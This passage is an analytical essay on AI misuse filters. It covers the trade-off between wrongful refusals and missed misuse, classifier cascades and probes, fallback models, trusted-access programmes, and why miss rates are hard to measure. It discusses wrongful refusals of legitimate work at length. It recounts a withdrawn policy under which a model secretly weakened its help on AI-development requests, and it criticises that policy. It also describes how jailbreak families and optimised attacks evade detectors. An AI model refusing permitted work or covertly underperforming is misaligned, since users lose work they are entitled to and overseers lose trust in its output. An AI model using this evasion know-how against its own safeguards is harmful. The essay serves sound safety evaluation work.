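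If the 7.6-point drop that Kireyev found for GPT-4o on general traffic applied to every wrongful refusal, the 0.38% filter would end about 29,000 extra conversations a day and the 0.05% filter about 3,800. These numbers are only illustrative. Kireyev studied prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and the models were right to refuse some of them. Kireyev also warns against applying the results to consumer products, because many users of the two platforms were enthusiasts and testers. Users who give up on a conversation may also return the next day.

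Surveys and experiments show that people dislike refusals, but it is less clear that refusals lower their opinion of the product. Kireyev cites an analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, and the AI refused none, two or four of them. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, lower than for false answers. But their overall rating of the AI, which included trust and intention to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups.

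That result is only partly reassuring for anyone who runs a strict filter. The AI in the experiment refused because of uncertainty about the answer, not suspected misuse. The participants were also rating answers to questions the researchers had chosen, so a refusal didn't stop them from finishing their own work.

Dislike of refusals is also poor evidence that the refusals are wrong. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people imaginary motives, some honest and some malicious, and had them rate different responses to the same requests. The participants preferred a full answer whatever their motive. A general answer without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The harm from a wrongful refusal therefore depends partly on what the user gets instead of the answer.

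Evidence that people switch models is mostly anecdotal. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff asked their usual cloud model to help with the investigation, but it refused, so they moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). This delayed their response, and most organisations could not have switched so quickly. It is a good example of a harmful wrongful refusal, but only one case.

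User complaints also suggest that filters refuse legitimate requests, but they are weak evidence. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts over 30 reports in April 2026 from users of Anthropic's coding tool, who said the filter had blocked harmless work. Most people don't file a report, so the number of wrongful refusals could be close to the number of complaints or in the thousands.

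Better numbers will be hard to get. As Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains, open-weight models run on people's own computers, where the developers can't see what anyone asks. A company can count the customers who leave, but it can't easily tell whether refusals were the reason or where they went.

Attackers can switch models too. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored groups banned by AI companies moved to models they run themselves. If those models are less capable, the bans still made the attackers' work harder, but switching because of refusals makes honest users' work harder in the same way.

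### How much each refusal costs

People who favour stricter filters can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. The total harm depends on the number of refusals and the harm each one does, which may be very small. If 380,000 people each lose ten seconds rewording a question, they lose about 1,060 hours in total. If each loses an hour, the total is 380,000 hours, or 360 times as much.

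The volume also looks less alarming for a single user. If wrongful refusals were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get about 28 a year at a rate of 0.38%, and about four at 0.05%. They fall mostly on certain users, who may fare much worse, but for everyone else either rate is probably a minor nuisance.

The reply works best where a refused user can easily get help another way, such as by rewording the question or asking a slightly weaker model. It is weak in cases like the one at Hugging Face, where the refusal came during an emergency. A company that wants to rely on this reply should find out how long refused users take to get what they needed, and how many never do.

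Volume still matters when a company compares two settings. Suppose that lowering the wrongful-refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% means missing 50 more of the 1,000 harmful requests each day. The company avoids 330,000 wrongful refusals a day, or 6,600 for each extra miss, so the looser setting is better as long as a miss is less than 6,600 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a better filter achieves the lower rate without missing more misuse, the company should use it whatever the relative harm of the two errors.

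## The view that a single threshold is the wrong thing to tune

Some engineers think the argument over thresholds gets too much attention, because a better filter is worth having however one weighs the two errors. Moving the threshold of a given filter only trades wrongful refusals against missed misuse. These engineers think a company should work on separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately, responding more mildly when the filter flags a request, and finding out who is asking.

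Manufacturers of biometric systems do all of these things. They build better sensors and matching algorithms. A phone that fails to recognise its owner lets them enter a passcode. When a score is doubtful, a system can also require more evidence, as an automatic passport gate does when it sends a traveller to an officer.

### A better curve

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence that engineers can improve the trade-off curve for misuse filters. Cunningham and colleagues built the system in steps and tested each version against paid attackers, who could earn up to $35,000 by getting a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer.

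| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

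Judging the answer together with the prompt halved the vulnerability rate but took 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer.

The cascade reduced compute again. A small classifier checks all traffic, and a larger one, which uses about three times as much compute, checks only what the small one flags. Since a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, that stage could flag about 10% of traffic. The cascade then uses 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, with a third going to the first check and a tenth to the second. Newer, more efficient classifiers supplied the rest of the saving.

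In the final version, a probe screens exchanges first, at almost no cost. During the month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the system had refused every escalated exchange, it would have refused about 110 times as many. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

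A cascade saves money, but it doesn't make the larger classifier more accurate. The second stage can clear an exchange that the first one flagged, but it never receives the ones that the first stage missed. The gain in accuracy comes from combining scores. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On stored attacks, this pairing did much better than either part alone, and better than a pair of ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe adds more information than a second classifier would.

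In the worked example with two normal distributions, a filter whose mean scores for harmless requests and misuse are 3 standard deviations apart misses 54% of misuse when it refuses 0.1% of harmless requests. Averaging its score with that of an equally good filter whose errors are independent increases the separation to 3 × √2, or about 4.2, and reduces misses to 12% at the same refusal rate for harmless requests. If the two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, misses fall only to 35%.

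The final version beats the first on cost, vulnerabilities and refusals, which moving a threshold could not achieve. The comparison with the cascade is less clear, because the final version refuses more traffic (0.050% against 0.036%), so part of its lower vulnerability rate may come from a stricter setting. Attackers also found only one vulnerability in the final version, which is limited evidence. If it had been no better than the first, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. But the later attackers had sample questions and marking schemes to practise on, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find.

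The results for universal jailbreaks support the same conclusion. Four attacks on the first version got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, and one attack on the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from the cascade, though experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody got all eight from the final version in about 1,700 hours. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Two techniques of the kind that evaded the first version cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

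When both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A system can therefore have a better trade-off curve for the public as a whole but a worse one for chemists.

### Fewer fallbacks, and what happened to misses

In August 2026, Anthropic revised the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, which had diverted nearly all biology requests since launch. It rewrote the filter's constitution, the list of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, wrote new training data from the revised rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

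The change mostly helped people asking everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors and nurses doing clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a filter that separates harmful from harmless requests better, or from a higher threshold. Anthropic's account suggests both, since its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end and Anthropic also describes the filter's judgement as finer. The filter in the worked example refuses 4.3% of harmless requests and misses 10% of misuse. Raising its threshold until refusals fall by 85% would triple the misses, to 30%. A retrained filter could cut refusals by as much and still miss only 10%, if it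 moved the mean scores of harmless and harmful requests from 3 to about 3.8 standard deviations apart. Someone who sees only the number of fallbacks can't tell which of the two happened.

To tell them apart, outsiders would need the miss rate on the same attacks before and after the change. Anthropic's announcement says only that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. This is weak evidence in a domain where the company thinks a single miss could be catastrophic.

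Anthropic published much more about cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters than with Fable 5's previous filters. On misses, Anthropic reported these results in the model's system card:

- The filters caught essentially everything in a test set of harmful exchanges. A test that a filter passes almost perfectly can't reveal a slight decline, however.
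- An automated attacker, allowed 400 calls to the model per task, had about as much success as it did against Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did end up with one, but a weaker model supplied the crucial steps.
- Gray Swan, another outside tester, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

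These results make a large rise in misses unlikely, but Anthropic had also changed what counts as a miss. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters often blocked, though it still isn't allowed to search compiled programs or write exploits. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Attackers can read open-source code too, however. Some of the 60% therefore comes from the new rule rather than from better detection of misuse. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in source code and then exploits it has misused the model, but is no longer counted as a miss. Biometrics has no equivalent, because a phone manufacturer can't reduce false rejects by redefining who the owner is.

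The trend has continued with Fable 5.2, released in November. Blocked requests fell 55% in early tests, and Anthropic considers the protection no weaker than before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

### A milder response

A company can also reduce the harm of each wrongful refusal by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrongful refusal is relative to a missed misuse, so making wrongful refusals less harmful justifies a stricter filter.

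Suppose the filter in the worked example used a fallback that did the user only 0.1 units of harm, compared with 1 for a refusal and 10,000 for a missed misuse. The best likelihood-ratio threshold would drop from 10 to 1. The filter would divert 6.7% of harmless requests to the fallback instead of refusing 1.2%, and missed misuse would fall from 23% to 6.7%. Total harm per million requests would fall from 34,900 units to about 13,400, even though the filter would wrongly flag more than five times as many harmless requests. Someone who compared only the rates of wrongful flags would think the second filter was much worse for users.

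That calculation overstates the benefit of fallback, because the attacker also gets an answer from the weaker model. If the weaker model is half as dangerous in an attacker's hands, diverting a harmful request prevents only half the harm, and the best threshold is 2. If it is nine-tenths as dangerous, the best threshold is back at 10, and fallback no longer justifies a stricter filter. The weaker model answers everyone, and this is its main difference from a passcode, which is a second test that lets the owner in and keeps a stranger out.

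The choice of fallback model is therefore a separate setting to tune. Fable 5.1 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Opus 5 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits in 52% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 in an earlier test. Using Opus 5 for flagged cybersecurity requests would give more help to both honest security engineers and attackers.

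A fallback is sometimes more than a small nuisance. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that users of Fable 5 reported harmless requests tripping the filters and sessions stopping mid-task. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that terms central to routine defensive work triggered the fallback far more often than the roughly 5% Anthropic had reported. Both can be true, since Anthropic's figure was an average over all users' sessions, most of which have nothing to do with security. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

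### Restrictions that users could not see

Fallback reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal partly because users know about it. For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic tried a response that users couldn't see. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would limit its own effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity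 requests do, and developers using the API receive a reason. Anthropic also edited the system card to say that these restrictions no longer differ in kind from its other safeguards.

The original reasoning has some merit, since secrecy can reduce wrongful refusals. An attacker who gets a clear refusal knows to reword the request, and a company that expects rewording needs a wider margin, which blocks more honest people.

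Wrongly flagging a legitimate request does much more harm if the filter secretly weakens its help than if it visibly switches to a fallback. The hidden response is like a phone that reacts to a doubtful fingerprint by unlocking with some of the owner's messages missing. A researcher who sees a fallback can switch tools in a few minutes, but one who receives deliberately weakened help may spend a day on bad code or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. If a visible mistake wastes five minutes and a hidden one wastes an eight-hour day, the hidden filter can make at most one ninety-sixth as many mistakes without wasting more time overall.

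Hidden restrictions also make mistakes harder to count. Users can't report a wrongful refusal they never noticed, so the company loses one of its main ways of checking its claim of very few false positives. Other users have to wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate. Anthropic was right to give the policy up. Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction altogether, but whether such requests are harmful at all is a separate question.

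### Knowing who is asking

Filters could also use evidence from outside the request, because an honest expert and an attacker can send the same words and get the same score.

Anthropic has two trusted-access programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for research and development, while its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. The Cyber Verification Program first offered looser filters on less capable models, and security teams can now also apply for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

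OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI says this helps it distinguish credible, well-governed users from people with no legitimate scientific need. The cybersecurity counterpart is Daybreak Blue. Defenders outside that programme get almost no help from GPT-6 Astra with proof-of-concept exploits.

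Vetting users changes the base rate of harmful requests, which changes the best threshold. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about virology. Half come from vetted professionals, and one in a million of their requests is harmful. The other half come from everyone else and include 10 harmful requests. The cost ratio is again 10,000, and the filter is the one from the worked example.

| | Professionals wrongly refused | Others wrongly refused | Total wrongful refusals | Harmful requests missed |
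|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6,700 | 0.67 |
| Best threshold for each group | 0.12% | 10.2% | 5,200 | 0.44 |
| Looser threshold for professionals only | 0.12% | 6.7% | 3,400 | 0.69 |

Setting a separate threshold for each group lowers both errors, which no change to a single threshold could do. Knowing who is asking therefore has the same kind of effect as improving the filter.

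The gain depends on how good the vetting is. Suppose an attacker steals one professional's account and sends 100 harmful requests. The base rate of harmful requests among professionals rises from one in a million to about 1 in 500, and the best likelihood-ratio threshold for the whole group falls from 100 to 0.05, far stricter than for the general public. If the threshold stayed at 100, the filter would miss about half of the attacker's requests. This explains why OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its scientific reputation before granting access. A skilled insider who turns malicious could also do more harm with the same answer than an amateur, which is a reason to keep some filters on for everyone.

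### Objections to trusted access

Access programmes favour people who belong to institutions. OpenAI offers special access for life scientists to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic likewise asks about eligible organisations on its sign-up page for Mythos. In September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. An independent security researcher, or a biologist at a small laboratory outside the United States, may be just as honest as someone at an approved institution but have no way to show it.

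The table shows how vetting can make such people worse off. Once the professionals have left the general pool, the remaining requests are more suspicious on average, so the best threshold for them is stricter. Their rate of wrongful refusals rises from 6.7% to 10.2%, although they have done nothing different. A company can avoid this by loosening the filter for professionals and leaving everyone else's unchanged, as in the last row. Wrongful refusals then fall by half and misses hardly change. In the example, the total harm from errors is about 8% higher than with the best pair of thresholds. That seems a small increase to accept to avoid punishing people who lack a university address.

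Privacy is a harder problem, because a company has to know more about a person to judge them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days in almost all cases. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the purposes of this retention include detecting abuse spread over many requests and reducing false positives. Honest users therefore get fewer refusals partly by accepting more surveillance. Anthropic says that it logs all human access to the data and doesn't use it to train new models.

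Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began to introduce in the autumn of 2026, keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. This weakens the objection for companies such as a bank or a hospital, but not for an individual who would rather not tell an AI company who they are and what they're working on.

Trusted access also gives developers the power to decide whether a person's work is legitimate, whereas a fingerprint reader only checks whether people are who they claim to be. Legitimacy is much more contestable than identity, and the company judging it may have its own interests at stake. The restriction on AI-development requests raises this concern because the people it affected included researchers who might build competing models. Anthropic may have had only safety in mind, but outsiders can't easily check.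 Involving the government reduces the company's discretion but adds the government's own priorities, which may have more to do with nationality than with danger.

These are good reasons to publish the criteria, offer a route for individuals and allow appeals, but weaker reasons to have no programme. Without one, the developer still decides what each person can access, by applying one filter to everyone, and the professionals in the example are wrongly refused more than 50 times as often.

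### The thresholds that remain

Each of these improvements adds its own thresholds. A cascade needs one score for escalating and another for blocking. A fallback needs a score for switching models, and each group of users needs its own setting. Even admission to a trusted-access programme requires a threshold, and the company can err by letting in an impostor or turning away an honest scientist.

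Some of these thresholds are much easier to set than the original one. When the first stage of a cascade escalates a harmless exchange, the company pays for a little extra computing and can calculate the cost exactly. The admission threshold is the hardest to set, because an honest scientist who is turned away may lose access to the best model for months, while an attacker who gets in faces the loosest filters the company offers.

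## Whether the two error rates of a misuse filter can be measured

The cost-based rule, the ceilings and the break-even calculation all require measured error rates at each threshold. It is reasonable to assume that these are available for a fingerprint reader. With a misuse filter, a company can measure wrongful refusals fairly well if it is careful about what it counts. Its figure for missed misuse is much less reliable, because it depends on disputed labels and on which attackers the company happened to test.

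### Requests that nobody can label

A biometric tester knows the right answer to every comparison, such as whether two fingerprints came from the same person, because volunteers enrol under their own names. A file sometimes carries the wrong name, but the tester can check whose fingerprint it is.

With a dual-use request, it may be impossible to establish whether the purpose is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that concerned it. The people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists who had got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their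 research. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) reports that Anthropic shut down the research because it could not determine whether the work was legitimate.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The experiments would have altered how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, though the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as to a more dangerous virus. Whether the refusal was an error depends on whether the applicant wanted a vaccine or a weapon. Investigators who looked into these cases still couldn't tell honest users from malicious ones, so a filter that scores a single exchange has little chance of doing so. Hiding one's location looks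 suspicious, but an honest scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service would have to do it too.

A user's intent can be clear even when each request looks harmless. Anthropic reports that a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers and draft requests for quotes. The manager's briefings to a director openly described evading European trade controls, but each request to Claude seemed "individually mundane". Other users split their work on weapons software across sessions so that no single session revealed what the work was for. A tester who labels one request at a time would call many of these requests harmless, while one who labels whole accounts would count every request that got through as a miss.

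Disputed labels distort the miss rate much more than the wrongful-refusal rate. Suppose a million requests include 10 that are clearly harmful and 100 that experts disagree about. The filter flags 8 of the 10, 60 of the 100, and 400 of the rest. If the disputed requests are harmless, the filter misses 20% of misuse. If they are harmful, it misses 42 out of 110, or 38%. The wrongful-refusal rate is 0.046% in the first case and 0.040% in the second. That difference hardly matters to the public as a whole, but it matters a lot to the people who sent the disputed requests, because if those requests are harmless, the filter wrongly refused 60% of them.

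A company can avoid judging users' intent by labelling requests according to its written rules, as Anthropic does with virology. Testers then have a correct label for most requests, but the error rates measure how well the filter follows the rules, which may differ from how much harm it prevents.

Graders also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared two published AI judges and found that they agreed on 82.8% of the answers both had scored. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 answers that a benchmark had labelled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. A filter that let all 40 through would have 40 misses by the benchmark's labels but 3 by the stricter test.

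### Shares of different totals

The figure companies most often publish is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a filter blocks or diverts. Anyone with the logs can compute it without labelling any requests. On general traffic, it approximates the wrongful-refusal rate well. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests and 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, at most 1 flag in 50 is correct, so the wrongful-refusal rate is at least 0.049%. On narrow traffic, the two rates can differ widely. If a tenth of the requests about some pathogen were harmful, a 10% flag rate could come from a perfect filter or from one that flagged only requests from honest scientists.

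The choice of total, sessions or requests, makes an even bigger difference. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5%, was a share of sessions, but the filters check every request, as Anthropic explains to users. Suppose 5% of sessions contain a flag and each session has 100 requests. If flags fell on requests independently, the filter would flag about 0.05% of requests. If flags clustered, so that half the requests in each affected session were flagged, it would flag 2.5%, about fifty times as many.

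*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A rate that high is compatible with one under 5% in everyday use, because a benchmark can consist entirely of the kind of work that a filter is built to detect.

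| Published figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | sessions in which a filter fired | all Fable 5 sessions soon after launch |
| 0.05% | flags by the last version of Constitutional Classifiers++ | traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial |
| 4.7% | refusals by GPT-6 Astra | benign requests that SecureBio chose |
| 6.7% | flags by Google DeepMind's probe | harmless security questions that resemble attacks |
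| 100% | fallbacks by Fable 5 | ProgramBench |

Nobody can rank these filters from this table. A reader who tried would have to put Fable 5's filter both third and last.

The percentage reductions that Anthropic announced for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (85%, about 60% and 55%) are just as hard to combine. Compounded, they would give a fall of 97%, but they cover different subjects and count different things. Without the starting rates, outsiders can't work out how many harmless requests the filters block now.

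### How many errors a test has to find

George Doddington, one of the engineers behind the DET curve, proposed the rule of 30 as a rough guide to how large a test must be. A tester needs to observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one.

The rule follows from how much counts vary by chance. If errors are rare and independent, and a test produces *k* of them on average, the standard deviation of the count is about √*k*. About 90% of counts fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the relative error at 90% confidence is about 1.645 ÷ √*k*, or 0.30 for 30 errors.

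The number of requests a test needs is 30 divided by the error rate. If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the test needs about 60,000 harmless requests. Measuring the rate to within 10% of its true value would take about 270 errors, and therefore about 540,000 requests. A company with millions of users receives that many in a day, and has to check by hand only the ones the filter flags.

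The assumption that test requests are independent is weak. If 60,000 requests come from 600 people, a toxicologist among them may account for a large share of the errors, and a different 600 people could give quite a different error rate. Speaker recognition has the same problem. In data from NIST's 1997 evaluation, the false-alarm rate changed by a factor of nine between random selections of speakers. Testers should therefore count people as well as requests.

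The same arithmetic makes the miss rate nearly impossible to measure on real traffic. Measuring a miss rate of 1% takes about 3,000 harmful requests. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample would need 300 million requests to include that many, and reviewers would have to read every request in it that the filter let through. They can save time by reading mostly requests that scored just below the threshold, but they will overlook harmful requests that the filter scored as plainly innocent. In practice, companies test on attacks they have collected or written, so the miss rate they measure describes those attacks rather than real traffic.

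Good filters often miss nothing in a test, and people easily read too much into that result. A filter with a true miss rate of 3 ÷ *n* would still catch all *n* independent attacks in a test about 5% of the time. Zero misses in 300 such attacks is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 1%.

That limit holds only if the attacks could have succeeded. Bhatti and Vaddina examined four protective settings for AI agents. Each had been tested with 130 attempted attacks, none of which succeeded. By their slightly more cautious formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.8%. But 30 of the attempts had no matching run without protection, and another 30 were of a kind that never succeeded even without it. Based on the remaining 70, the rate could be as high as 5.1%. After they also matched the way the agents had been run, only 10 informative attempts remained,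 and the limit rose to 31%. A company that reports zero misses should also report how many of the same attacks work with the filter switched off.

### Thresholds on new data

These limits account only for sampling error. They assume that future requests will be of the same kind as the test requests, and that assumption can fail badly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents, with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. From that result, the false-reject rate should have been below 1.6%. When the harmless tasks changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. The request templates and the source formats both changed, so their effects can't be separated.

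Tehabsim and colleagues ran a larger test on four open chat models. They studied four detectors that detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, plus a simpler one that scores how unusual the text is. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then tested it on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. They had used only 200 prompts to set each threshold, so some deviation from 5% was likely by chance, but most combinations deviated more than chance would explain.

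A score can depend on the style of a text as well as its harmfulness. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that one of their probes separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful text from harmless. The thresholds they had set to block 1% of one harmless collection also did not block 1% of others.

The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on real traffic. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends this for a different task, detecting hidden triggers in a model, where the signal carried over to new kinds of text but the threshold did not. It also reduced wrongful flags in the jailbreak study, where MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of real prompts after Tehabsim and colleagues used such prompts to reset its threshold. But much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that was too strict. On Llama-2, average detection over twelve families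 of attack fell from 96.5% to 57% after the reset.

Detection also varied widely around the average. On Llama-3, MTK caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of one family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of that family when it flagged 7.6%. If the scores followed two normal distributions with the same area under the ROC curve, detection at the 5.4% setting would be about 73%. The worked example uses smooth curves for convenience, but a real filter's detection rate can jump after a small change in threshold. A company that tested only one setting could be on either side of such a jump without knowing it.

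New kinds of request can also make the whole curve worse, and then no threshold will restore the old error rates. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well software could predict, from the text of a request, which AI models would give a harmful answer. They were studying systems that choose a model for each request, so they did not test a filter's threshold. The area under the ROC curve was 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.651 when whole categories were new. Guessing would give 0.5. If the scores for the two classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the distance between their means would shrink from 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.55. A filter for catastrophic misuse exists partly to catch misuse that nobody has thought of yet, which is also a new category.

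### Attackers who make an effort

The false-accept rate of a fingerprint reader assumes impostors who present their own fingers. ISO/IEC deals with deliberate deception in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers "presentation attacks" such as holding a photograph, a mask or a moulded fingertip up to the sensor. Testers report two error rates for the part of the system that detects fakes:

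- the attack presentation classification error rate, the share of fakes that it takes for genuine
- the bona fide presentation classification error rate, the share of genuine presentations that it takes for fakes.

Another figure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks in which the system as a whole accepts the attacker as the target.

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each type of fake, because an average would depend on how many of each type the laboratory happened to make, and a thief will use the type that works. Misuse filters need separate rates for the same reasons. MTK's average miss rate on Llama-3 was 26%, but an attacker who knew which family to use would have faced a miss rate of 99.8%.

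A filter's miss rate can differ between ordinary and deliberate misuse as much as a fingerprint reader's does. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts that an automated attack had optimised against it, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. A separate guard model let through 3% under one automated attack and 19% under another, although the second had only a thirtieth of the search budget. A miss rate therefore depends on both the filter and the attacker. Google's probes also varied by attack, missing 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories.

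Testers also need to attack the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed used tests of individual safeguards to predict how seven would behave together. They underestimated successful attacks wherever they could measure the difference. They also underestimated wrongful refusals, predicting a rate of 60% but measuring 83%.

### Repeated tries

An attacker whom a filter blocks can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

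1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.997% | practically 100% |

Biometric systems limit how many times an attacker can try. Apple's devices ask for a passcode after five failed matches, so a stranger with a 1 in 50,000 chance per try has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance overall. An AI company can't easily copy this limit. A toxicologist could be wrongly flagged five times in one morning and would have no passcode to fall back on, and an attacker who is locked out can open another account.

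Tries against a filter are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats the same attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one attack twice against a model with no safeguards, the two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. In the extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that 1 harmful request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. A hundred tries at a randomly chosen request would then have a 1% chance of at least one success, while the formula predicts 63%.

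But the formula understates the danger from a capable attacker, who changes something after each refusal and whose fiftieth try may be far better than the first.

### Measuring effort instead

Since the miss rate depends so much on the attacker, some testers report how much work it takes to get past a filter. Bhatti and Vaddina trace this idea to a 1993 paper on computer security by Littlewood and colleagues, and note that Topol applied it to jailbreaks in 2026. The measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded will do so in the next hour or query.

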